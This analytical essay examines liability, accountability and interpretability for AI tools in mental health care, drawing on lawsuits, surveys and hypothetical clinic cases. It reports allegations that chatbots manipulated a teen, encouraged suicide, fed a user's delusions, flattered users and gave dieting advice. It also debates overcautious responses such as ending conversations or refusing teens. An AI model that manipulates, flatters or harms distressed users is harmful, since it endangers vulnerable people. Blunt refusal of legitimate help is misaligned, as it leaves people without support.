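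One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal mistakes. Public attention focused largely on those mistakes, although years of automation had given the pilots few chances to practise flying by hand at high altitude.

Matthias wrote about who deserves blame and Elish about who receives it, so both could be right about the same death. A court would then be blaming someone who does not deserve it.

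### One death under four liability rules

Suppose a psychiatric hospital in a farming district buys a suicide-risk tool that its developer built from city hospital records. The developer instructs buyers to test the tool on their own patients first, but the hospital never does. A 58-year-old farmer comes in after telling his wife that the family would be better off without him. The tool rates his risk as low. A psychiatrist talks to him for twenty minutes, finds him tired but calm, and sends him home without calling his wife. He dies by suicide four days later. An investigation finds that the tool misses high-risk patients far more often in this district than it did in the cities.

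Madeira and colleagues compare four ways of assigning liability in such a case and favour one of them, layered accountability, for psychiatry. The other three come from earlier work by the legal scholars Bottomley and Thaldar.

Under a reliance model, a clinician who reasonably relies on a validated system is at least partly protected. The psychiatrist would point out that the hospital had approved the tool. Her protection would then depend on what "validated" means. She may be safe if the developer's tests in the cities count, but she is exposed to liability if only local tests do, even though testing was not her job and nobody may have told her that the hospital had skipped it. The reliance model also encourages automation bias, because a colleague who thinks a low-scoring patient looks dangerous would have a legal reason to go along with the score.

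A deviance model treats the software as one more instrument and leaves the clinician fully liable. This gives the widow an obvious person to sue, and the court can ask the familiar question of whether a competent psychiatrist would have discharged this man without speaking to his wife. She might well win, and deserve to. But the court would not rule on the untested tool, so the psychiatrist would take the blame, shielding the hospital and the developer.

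The deviance model also gives the wrong party a reason to be careful. A local test might cost €50,000 and prevent deaths that would otherwise lead to €200,000 in compensation. The test saves the hospital money if the hospital pays that compensation, but is only an expense if the psychiatrist or her insurer pays. The psychiatrist cannot order a test herself, so her main way to reduce her risk is to admit more patients. This problem is smaller where hospitals pay for their employees' mistakes, as they generally do under Italian civil law.

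Layered accountability divides responsibility according to who controlled each source of risk and could have prevented the harm. Here the hospital would probably bear the largest share, because it put an untested tool into routine use. The psychiatrist would answer for the short interview and the missing phone call. The developer's warning to buyers to test the tool counts in its favour, but its share would grow if its salespeople had promised that the tool worked for all adults.

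This seems the fairest of the four, but it would be hard work for the widow. She would need evidence about the developer's data, the hospital's purchasing and the psychiatrist's interview, and each defendant would have a reason to blame the other two. Some legal systems would spare her much of this trouble by letting her collect the whole sum from one defendant, who would then have to recover the others' shares from them.

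A court would also have to decide how much a local test could have revealed. If four of the hospital's patients die by suicide in a year, a good tool that identifies 80 percent of such patients has an 18 percent chance of missing at least two of the four. A poor tool that identifies only half has a 31 percent chance of identifying at least three. The hospital could hardly tell the two tools apart from one year of its own data. A small hospital would need several years of records or help from neighbouring hospitals. A court should not assume that a quick check would have saved the farmer.

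The remaining option is to pay compensation without proof of fault, from insurance or a public fund. New Zealand already does this for injuries from medical treatment. The widow would not have to show that anyone was careless, though the fund would still need a rule for deciding whether the tool had contributed to the death. She might be compensated without learning why the hospital had not tested the tool. Madeira and colleagues worry that such a scheme would give hospitals and developers too little reason to prevent harm unless regulators also audit them and the fund can recover its money from those at fault.

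That last condition suggests a combination in which a fund could pay the widow quickly, then seek repayment from the hospital, the developer and the psychiatrist according to how much control each had over what went wrong. The fund would have the lawyers and technical experts that she lacks.

### What liability pressure does to psychiatrists

Italian law already places doctors in a "position of guarantee", which obliges them to protect their patients from harm. For psychiatrists, this duty extends to preventing patients from hurting themselves or others, and Italy's Supreme Court has frequently held psychiatrists criminally liable for what their patients did.

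*Vox clamantis in deserto* (Scognamiglio, Morena and colleagues, 2023) details the Italian survey on defensive practice that Madeira and colleagues cite. Of the 254 psychiatrists who answered online, 153 (60 percent) said they practised defensive medicine with at least half of their patients, and 15 said they never did. For suicidal patients, 138 said that at least half the time they advised hospital admission even when the patient's mental state did not warrant it.

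They also asked about compulsory treatment. Forty-six psychiatrists (18 percent) said they had required it for at least half of their patients while thinking mostly of their own legal position. Another 110 said they had done so with a few patients. The higher answers are hard to take literally, since few psychiatrists can be forcing treatment on half their patients, and some respondents may have been thinking only of their compulsory cases. But it is worrying that well over half admitted requiring treatment at least occasionally mostly with their own legal position in mind.

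Fear of the law seems to influence defensive practice more than having faced a complaint does. The fifty respondents who had faced a complaint from a patient or relative were no more likely than the others to report defensive practice (r = −0.010). Psychiatrists who believed that their legal position harmed the care of difficult patients were more likely to report it (r = 0.306), as were younger psychiatrists. *Predictors of Defensive Practices among Italian Psychiatrists* (Morena, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2023), a further analysis of the same survey, also linked defensive practice to having fewer years of experience and to being female, according to Madeira and colleagues.

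The survey is good evidence that many Italian psychiatrists think liability distorts their decisions. Its estimate of how many is less reliable, because the researchers recruited partly through social media, and people who worry about lawsuits had more reason to answer. The survey also had no comparison group under milder rules, so it cannot show how much of the behaviour the law causes.

It also contained no questions about AI. A low risk score from an AI might reassure a nervous psychiatrist enough to discharge someone who doesn't need to be in hospital, but a high score might make her feel that she could never defend a discharge in court.

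One result, however, is relevant to the reliance model. Italian law excludes criminal punishment for lack of skill if a practitioner has followed official guidelines. When the researchers asked psychiatrists why they followed guidelines, 70 percent cited both the evidence and protection in court, and 12 percent said they did so mostly to protect themselves. If following a validated score brought the same protection, some psychiatrists would probably follow it for the same reason, regardless of their own assessment of the patient.

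### Suing under European law

The EU has put much more effort into preventing harm from AI than into compensating people for it. The AI Act imposes duties on developers and deployers but doesn't create a right to damages. A court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable conduct, but a hospital can comply with the Act and still use a tool negligently. A psychiatrist can also meet the standard of care by overriding a compliant tool that doesn't fit her patient.

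If the farmer's widow lived in the EU, her best new option would be the revised Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI-enabled products, so she would not have to prove that the developer was careless. She would still have to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Because this is a directive, she would have to rely on her country's law implementing it.

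The developer holds most of the evidence, so the directive makes her task easier in several ways, as Madeira and colleagues explain:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
- The court can presume that the tool was defective if the developer does not disclose that evidence, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.
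- If she establishes a defect of a kind likely to cause this sort of damage, the court can presume that it did.

These rules give developers a financial reason to care about interpretability. Under ordinary rules of proof, a developer benefits when nobody can explain its model, because the claimant cannot show what went wrong. Under the directive, that difficulty may lead the court to presume a defect, which the developer must then rebut with evidence.

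The directive also covers psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. Someone who developed a diagnosable disorder after months of conversations with a defective chatbot could have a claim. The directive does not count loss of liberty as damage in itself, although this is one of the main harms a risk tool can do in psychiatry. A man whom a hospital detained for a week because a tool wrongly gave him a high risk score would therefore probably have no claim unless the detention made him ill.

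The widow's strongest complaint is against the hospital, which ignored the warning that the developer supplied with the tool. Product liability is little help with that complaint. To sue the hospital for negligence, she has to rely on national law, which varies by country. Spain, for example, has created an agency to supervise AI, but whether a clinician acted reasonably is still a question of ordinary Spanish negligence law.

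The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have provided for disclosure of evidence. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causation where someone had breached a relevant duty and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output and the damage. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement. Madeira and colleagues think the withdrawal leaves a serious gap.

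The loss may matter less for clinical decision support than for other uses. In the farmer's case, the hospital's failure to test the tool did not influence the low score, but it meant that nobody knew the score was unreliable. The proposal's recitals also left out cases in which an AI system advises a person who then makes the decision, because the damage can be traced to that person. The proposal would therefore have done more for people harmed by a chatbot or by fully automated triage than for the farmer's widow, who would still have faced the usual difficulties of a malpractice case.

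### Tessa: who controlled the chatbot?

Layered accountability works best when everyone agrees who controlled what. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had designed it to guide users through a prevention programme using prewritten replies. In a randomised trial with 700 women, it had reduced concerns about weight and shape. The company Cass operated the software.

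In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her advice on dieting and losing weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot offline. Kate Wells described the dispute that followed for NPR in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023). Cass's chief executive said that an upgrade the previous year had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract allowed it. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it.

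If NEDA's account is right, the company changed a health product without telling the organisation whose name was on it. If Cass's account is right, NEDA had agreed to a feature it did not understand. In either case, NEDA could have found the problem by regularly reading a sample of Tessa's replies, which is part of a deployer's job. The trial provided no evidence that the new replies were safe, because the chatbot it tested could not generate them.

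Users saw a chatbot from a trusted charity and had no way of knowing that a company could change what it told them. A contract that required Cass to announce each change and NEDA to approve it in writing would have made it much easier to establish who was responsible. It might also have prevented the harm, because someone at the charity would have had to ask what the new feature did.

### The American chatbot lawsuits

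When someone uses a chatbot on their own, there is no clinician to sue, so the American cases are mostly against the companies. So far the rulings have dealt with whether and where the cases can proceed, and none of those described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her lawyers describe the case as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. She later told a Senate committee that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, as Chatlani reports in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*.

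In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She did not decide whether the allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties, including Google, told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, so a jury will probably never decide that either. They did not make the terms public.

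In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and gave him detailed instructions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

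OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, because its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on suicide. OpenAI also says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had told people who ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work.

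The misuse defence extends Elish's idea to users. When there is no pilot or psychiatrist between the system and the user, the nearest person to blame is the harmed user. OpenAI may still be right that his death had several causes, as suicides usually do. But a company that knows many distressed people confide in its chatbot can foresee that some will break a rule they have probably never read.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve ChatGPT cases be coordinated, including *Raine*, although the Raine family had opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the cases are now centralised in San Francisco.

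In the petition that led to this order, plaintiffs in several of the cases allege that ChatGPT's design was itself dangerous, citing its long-term memory of intimate details, its human-like displays of empathy, and its tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations. In *Raine*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

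These claims largely avoid Matthias's problem. The plaintiffs have to show that the design was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone at OpenAI could have predicted a particular reply. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the person harmed was often already unwell and the plaintiffs have to show what difference the design made.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. His mother's estate is suing separately in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 to dismiss or pause the federal case. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that led to the mother's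 death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that led to her son's suicide.

The number of cases is still growing. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main allegation is that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Because this allegation concerns OpenAI's public statements, the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Four private suits were filed in San Francisco the same day, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

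### Could heavier liability make chatbots less helpful?

Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that this kind of pressure could backfire. They say no company can prevent every suicide among its users. If a company may be liable for any conversation that someone later links to a death, its safest course is to give out a crisis line number at the first sign of sadness or to end the conversation. That may reduce its legal risk, but it can also leave the user ashamed, frustrated or more hopeless. Many people turn to a chatbot because they already know about crisis lines and want something else.

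Miers and Yeh also expect liability to discourage research. A company that builds a better way of detecting suicidal thoughts will sometimes fail to act on what it detects, and a plaintiff can use that failure against it. They point to social media companies, which responded to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning much discussion of suicide, including some that might have helped people. They want lawmakers to fund better systems and to consider a liability shield like Section 230, the American law that protects online services from most claims over what their users post.

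Their case that chatbots help people rests partly on a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Such reports deserve attention, but they come from people who were still alive and using the app, so they cannot show whether the app prevented more deaths than it contributed to. The argument about companies' incentives doesn't depend on that study, and the Italian survey makes the argument more plausible. If psychiatrists admit patients unnecessarily to protect themselves, a company may well end conversations for the same reason.

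No one has published a direct reply as detailed as their article, but Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association has raised the opposing concern. He told Chatlani that he had met families whose children died after conversations with chatbots that were in some cases extremely deceptive, and that such cases call for at least some guardrails.

There are also legal reasons to doubt a broad shield. Plaintiffs in the current cases have to prove that a defect or carelessness caused the harm, and linking a conversation to a death is not enough. The comparison with Section 230 is weak too. If a user posts something harmful on a website, the victim can at least try to sue that user. A chatbot's replies have no other author, so a shield for the company could leave the victim with nobody to sue and make Matthias's gap part of the law.

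OpenAI's behaviour gives each side some support. According to Thubron, the company responded to the Raine lawsuit by stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, then relaxed its restrictions on mental health conversations a month later. The lawsuit seems to have produced a change that years of voluntary principles had not. But Miers and Yeh predicted this kind of blunt response, and refusing to discuss suicide with teenagers could leave a frightened 16-year-old with nowhere to start looking for help.

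A narrower protection might address both concerns. As with the Italian rule on guidelines, a company could be protected from claims over a single bad reply if it had followed an independent standard for crisis conversations and tested its chatbot against that standard. It would remain liable for faults it knew about and did not fix. The standard would also have to count abandoning a distressed user as a failure, or companies would meet it by ending the conversation.

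## When do accountability and interpretability conflict?

Interpretability usually helps accountability, because a decision is easier to judge when you know the reasons for it. But an explanation can lead people to blame the wrong person, and the records that accountability requires can make patients less willing to talk.

A hypothetical 29-year-old man is seeing a psychologist for depression. Between appointments he can message the clinic through an app, and software scans the messages for signs of suicide risk. One day he writes, "I'm so tired of all this. At least my papers are in order, so my brother won't have to do it." The software flags the message, highlights the second sentence and alerts the psychologist.

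Similar systems already exist. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes one that a large national telehealth network used to find messages suggesting suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence. In October 2022 it screened 102,471 messages and caught 98 percent of the potential crises, and about two-thirds of its flags were correct. A typical message waited nine hours for a crisis specialist before the network introduced the system, and the daily median afterwards was between 8 and 13 minutes.

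Several people may want an explanation of the alert about the man's papers, but they need to know different things:

| Reader | Main question | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did someone call me, and what happens next? | That software scans his messages, which sentence led to the call, who has seen it and how to correct a mistake |
| Psychologist | Is he in danger now? | The sentence in context, how often such alerts are right, what the software has no data on and how soon she must respond |
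| Auditor | Does the system work, and is it fair? | Flagged and missed messages over many months, response times and what happened to patients in different groups |
| Court | Did someone fail in a duty? | Which version was running, who chose its settings, what the psychologist saw and did, and whether another response would probably have prevented the harm |

### Blame without control

Suppose the psychologist remembers that the man has a housing hearing on Friday and that his brother had offered to sort out the papers, so she decides to wait for their appointment on Thursday. On Wednesday he attempts suicide. Because the alert highlighted the sentence about the papers, a lawyer can say that she was shown the warning. If the alert had shown only "high risk", she could argue that she had no way of knowing what prompted it.

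The lawyer has a point, since the highlighted sentence gave the clinician a reason to call the patient, which a bare score would not have done. But she didn't choose the alert threshold or decide to receive thirty alerts on a day with seven appointments. If that workload is why she didn't call, the explanation has made her look more responsible without making her much more able to prevent the attempt, and she is in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

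*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that when software explains its decisions afterwards, the explanations can draw attention away from the company that built it. We blame people partly for the reasons they acted on, so software that offers reasons can start to look like something we can blame. An explanation can also make the affected person seem to have had control. For example, someone refused a bank loan for lack of collateral usually can't do anything about it, but the explanation makes the refusal look like his problem to fix. Developers could exploit both effects to avoid responsibility.

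This argument is mostly conceptual. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm, but those experiments do not show that adding an explanation increases the blame. The researchers mention only briefly that professionals who use a system may take on responsibility from its designers, and they leave the question to future work.

Companies can also shift responsibility to users without fully explaining their AI. *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* (Deveci and Ekmekci, 2026) examined four apps (Wysa, Youper, Amaha and Yuna). None fully explained to users how the AI reached its decisions, and the terms of service generally placed substantial responsibility on users while limiting the provider's liability.

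The psychologist's main legal risk is ignoring the alert. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Jurors might well be even harsher if the alert had included an explanation, though this is a guess.

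An explanation can also protect the clinician. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments that clinicians need explanations because they have to justify their judgements. If the man had been safe and the clinic had asked why she didn't send him to hospital, she could have justified her decision with the highlighted sentence and the date of the hearing. It is fair for an explanation to increase her responsibility only if it gave her something she could act on in the time she had.

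American device law raises a related problem. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes an independent-review condition for exemption from FDA device regulation. A developer could highlight a sentence to meet this condition, then claim the exemption and leave the psychologist as the main check on the product.

However, the exemption may not cover this alert. The National Law Review reports that the agency, under its January 2026 guidance, will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when applying this condition. Whether to call someone who may be suicidal is a highly time-critical decision.

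### Confidentiality and outside review

To find out whether the alerts work, someone outside the therapy has to look at what patients wrote and what clinicians did about it. But patients are more likely to speak openly if they expect few people to learn what they said and aren't afraid of what those people will do.

The best evidence on this comes from a study in which researchers, rather than software, did the monitoring. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) followed adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Participants answered short surveys on their phones three times a day for 30 days. If someone reported moderate or strong thoughts of killing themselves, a team member tried to contact them within 12 hours, usually by phone.

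Afterwards, 81 participants recalled having had suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 48 (59 percent) said they had hidden or understated the thoughts at least once, and 26 had done so more than once. Among those who had considered doing so, 70 to 80 percent said they did not want the team to contact them. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation. The team had explained its rules in detail beforehand, and none of its 78 check-ins led to a police visit or a hospital admission.

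Participants who had completed at least two check-ins were the most likely to understate their suicidal thoughts, at 65 percent. They may have learned how to avoid another call, or they may have had suicidal thoughts more often and so had more chances to understate them.

The study had no unmonitored group, and people also hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists, so the study cannot show how much concealment the monitoring caused. It also relied on participants' memories. But the reasons they gave suggest that the prospect of a phone call discouraged many of them from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Of the 43 people who suggested improvements, 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without certain safety procedures, while three said that knowing the team would check in had made them more comfortable.

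Confidentiality matters to some people apart from any fear of intervention. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey on disclosing suicidal thoughts to mental health professionals, 133 young people (26 percent) said one reason they stayed silent was that the professional might not keep the information confidential. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which chatbot users disguised parts of their experience to protect their privacy.

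A monitoring system can look better than it is when patients hide their crises from it. Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients go through a crisis, and 30 of them stop mentioning it in messages because they don't want a call. Software that catches 98 percent of crisis messages will find about 69 of the 100 patients. An auditor who checks only the messages people sent will still report that the software catches 98 percent.

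A good explanation could add to the problem. If the psychologist tells the man that the sentence about his papers set off the alert, he will know what to leave out next time.

### Too much detail for someone in distress

The auditor might want a record like this for the man's message: "Score 0.83, threshold 0.50. Baseline 0.15; putting affairs in order 0.29; hopelessness 0.17; previous overdose 0.14; personality disorder 0.08." With a few thousand such records, she could check whether the software gives too much weight to a diagnosis. If the man opens the same record on his phone that evening, he learns that the clinic's software treated a remark about his housing papers as a symptom and raised his score because of his diagnosis.

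Pendse and colleagues similarly worry that showing users a chatbot's intermediate reasoning might overwhelm them or make them feel pathologised in a hurtful way. They compare this reasoning to clinicians' private reflection on how their own reactions to a client might affect the treatment. They want users to get enough information, at a suitable pace, to keep their sense of agency, and they call for research on how to present it.

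Their comparison is reasonable, but withholding detail can also do harm. The man may need the line about the diagnosis if he wants to complain that the clinic treats him differently because of it. A clinic could also say that a record would upset a patient when it would mainly embarrass the clinic. The psychologist could instead go through the record with him at their next appointment, and the clinic could let him see all of it on request. He would then get the detail when he was better able to use it, with someone there to answer questions.

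### Reasons written for a court

Suppose that instead of waiting, the psychologist calls the man on Tuesday, and he says he was talking about the hearing. She might write:

"He says the papers are for Friday's hearing, which fits what he told me last week. I asked directly about suicide and he said no, but he took a while to answer. I mostly believe him. I'll call again after the hearing, because losing the flat would change things."

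If she is thinking about a lawsuit, she might write this instead:

"Alert reviewed. Patient denies suicidal ideation. Protective factors discussed. Crisis number provided. Risk assessed as low."

Both notes could be true, and the second covers everything a checklist might require. But a colleague who took over on Friday would learn far more from the first, especially that the result of the hearing matters. The first note could also show an auditor that the software confuses housing paperwork with preparations for suicide. The psychologist may leave these details out because a lawyer could read "mostly believe him" back to her in court.

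Madeira and colleagues warn that putting all the risk on clinicians may encourage this kind of defensive documentation. The Italian survey suggests that many psychiatrists already let legal fears influence their care. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about their legal position when their assessment differed from an AI recommendation. One psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

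The fuller note may be the better defence, because it shows that she considered this particular man and had a plan. But a worried clinician may not want to rely on that. Developers who fear lawsuits face the same temptation, and can attach a warning to every alert that it may be wrong and does not replace clinical judgement. Because the warning is true of every alert, the psychologist learns nothing from it about the one in front of her.

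### Is accuracy the price of interpretability?

How much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable, if any, depends on the data, though people often assume that some loss is inevitable. If there is a loss, a clinic that chose an interpretable model so that staff could answer for its alerts would miss patients whom an opaque model would have found. This problem arises in building the model and is separate from the question of who reads its explanations.

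Interpretable models seem to lose little accuracy on ordinary health records. In the comparison across seven American health systems, complex models were only slightly better than a regression. The telehealth system also used a fairly simple method, a keyword filter followed by logistic regression. On the October 2022 messages it had an AUC of 0.98, so it nearly always ranked a crisis message above an ordinary one. On an earlier test set of 481 messages its AUC was only 0.82, perhaps because that set contained fewer obviously harmless messages.

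The telehealth system also had an easier task than REACH VET. It had to recognise a crisis that someone had already described, whereas a suicide-risk model has to predict something that may happen months later.

The trade-off is more likely to be real when meaning depends on context. Someone might write, "I've given the dog to my sister. She'll be happier there." A keyword filter would probably miss this, so the regression behind the filter would never score the message. A language model might flag it as a warning, particularly if it had the earlier messages in which the writer said the dog was all he had. But the clinic would find it much harder to establish why the model flagged one message about a dog and not another.

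In such a case, many clinicians would choose the model that worked. In *Building a house without foundations*, an interview study of intensive-care professionals in 24 countries, most participants thought evidence that an application was safe and helpful mattered far more than explainability. They pointed out that they also didn't understand the workings of much of their other equipment. But intensive-care staff usually learn sooner than psychiatrists whether a warning was right.

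Deciding which model "worked" also requires considering more than accuracy. Madeira and colleagues give the example of a suicide-prediction tool that is more accurate but worse overall because it increases coercion.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. A clinic has 100 patients who are in serious danger. The older tool finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 200 other people. Staff call everyone on the list, and six people are detained in hospital unnecessarily. A new tool finds 84 and wrongly flags only 180, so it is better on both counts. But the managers are so impressed that they tell staff to send anyone with a high score for compulsory assessment, and unnecessary detentions rise to 40.

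The clinic has found four more people in danger and wrongly detained 34 more. Some people would accept that if the four would otherwise have died. But most people in serious danger do not die by suicide, and some of the 34 may avoid the clinic the next time they need help. Accuracy figures would not show how many deaths were prevented or how many people later avoided care.

In this example, the new policy causes the harm, and it could cause just as much with an interpretable tool. Interpretability would help only if it made staff more willing to question a score before acting on it, and the experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume it would.

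### Different explanations for different readers

The most obvious way to resolve the conflict is to give each reader a separate account. On Tuesday evening the app could tell the man, "Software flagged your message because of the sentence about your papers. Your psychologist called to see how you were. You can ask her to show you the full record." The psychologist would see the sentence in context and the software's error rate, while the auditor and the court would use the detailed record.

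Writing different accounts for different readers would help the distressed patient most, because the clinic would no longer have to choose between giving him a technical record and giving him no explanation. It would not reduce the psychologist's workload, make her notes franker or reassure a patient who dreads a phone call. It would also give considerable power to whoever writes the accounts. If the patient's version mentions the papers but leaves out the diagnosis, he may think he knows the full reason for the call when he knows only the least controversial part. All the versions should therefore come from the same record, and an auditor should be able to compare them.

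There is little evidence on how such explanations affect people in crisis. Knorr and Ammerman's participants received detailed information about the safety rules, yet most of those who recalled suicidal thoughts hid or understated them at some point. One participant wanted to know more about what would lead the team to make contact.

### The facts label

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, apply the idea of separate layers to whole products, using a label they developed within a committee of the American Psychiatric Association. The label has eight sections: identifying information, intended use, warnings, risks and limitations, model information, clinical evidence, accessibility, and privacy and security. The main layer is written for anyone who can read at the level of an 11- or 12-year-old. A second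 layer gives clinicians details such as the model's design, the methods of any clinical studies and whether a clinician can override its recommendations.

Something like this is clearly needed. Moon and colleagues cite a study in which 24 of 27 mental health apps had privacy policies that required at least a college-level education to understand. They also cite a 2021 investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found that the racial breakdown of the training data had been disclosed for only seven of 161 FDA-cleared AI devices.

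Before writing anything, the man could read on the label what the app collected and whether it was suitable in a crisis. That would make his consent more meaningful without requiring him to read the technical detail. However, the label describes the product and not his message, so he could not learn from it why the psychologist called.

The label could shift blame toward the developer or toward the psychologist. If the developer had falsely claimed that the software worked equally well for everyone, the label would be good evidence against the developer. But if the developer had warned that the software sometimes misreads practical remarks, a lawyer could ask why the psychologist hadn't taken that into account. The label has fields for contact details and for how the company handles complaints, but none for who is accountable if the product harms someone.

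Developers would fill in the label themselves, voluntarily. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may not want to publish unfavourable facts and that nobody has settled how to verify the answers independently. They presented drafts to clinicians but have not yet consulted patients or tested whether the label improves anyone's understanding or decisions. Their completed example is for an imaginary app for people with schizophrenia.

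### Restricted audit access

Restricted access would let auditors check the system without opening every patient's messages to them. The clinic could give them counts of alerts and detentions, along with response times, all broken down by group, and let a few named reviewers read messages only when the auditors could not answer a question from these figures. The software would log each time a reviewer opened a record. Madeira and colleagues call for strict rules on access to mental health data and its reuse, but they don't describe this arrangement or test one like it.

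An auditor can answer many questions with counts alone, such as whether alerts go unanswered for longer at night. Finding crises that the software missed is harder, because somebody has to read messages it did not flag. If one unflagged message in 10,000 is a missed crisis, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of finding even one. She would have to read 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance, and most of these would be private conversations with no bearing on the audit. Searching first among patients who later went to hospital would take far less reading, but it would overlook anyone whose crisis the hospital never learned about.

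Removing names helps only a little. Anyone who knew the man could recognise him from the brother, the housing hearing and the date.

Restricted access would probably reassure patients who worry about strangers reading their messages. It would do less for people like Knorr and Ammerman's participants, who mostly wanted to avoid the call. Knorr and Ammerman suggest offering to text these patients first, or showing them crisis resources in the app without contacting them. But their participants rarely used crisis resources on their own, so if a clinic stopped calling, patients might write more honestly but get less help.

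### Duties assigned by control

Layered accountability is the most direct remedy for misplaced blame. The developer would answer for how the software scores messages and whether its explanations are faithful. The clinic would answer for the alert threshold and staffing levels, and the psychologist for what she did with an alert she had time to read. She might also write franker notes if she didn't expect to be blamed for the clinic's decisions.

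Dividing responsibility for Wednesday's suicide attempt would make the confidentiality problem somewhat worse. A court would need to know how many alerts the psychologist had received, how the clinic had set the threshold and perhaps how the software had treated other patients' messages. It would need fewer records if it held the psychologist solely responsible.

The closest test is a randomised experiment by Liu and Wu (2026), *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. Ninety-six physicians diagnosed ten written cases, received advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answers. One group had no special instructions about responsibility. The others read either that they were fully responsible, that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, or that responsibility was "dynamic", with reminders of their accountability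 when they and the AI disagreed.

The physicians with dynamic responsibility got 72 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 59 percent in the group without instructions. Full responsibility made almost no difference, with 60 percent right. The physicians with equal responsibility got 50 percent right. That drop could be due to chance, but their confidence was also a significantly worse guide to whether they were right.

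This is some evidence against simply telling clinicians that everything is their responsibility. It also suggests showing the psychologist a short reminder when she is about to close an alert without calling. Liu and Wu caution that such reminders might lose their effect as people get used to them. The study had only 24 physicians in each group, the cases came from a medical licensing exam, and no patient could be harmed or sue.

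The experiment also divided responsibility only between physicians and developers, leaving out the organisation that deploys the software. In the psychologist's case, that organisation is the clinic, which sent her thirty alerts on a day when she had seven appointments.
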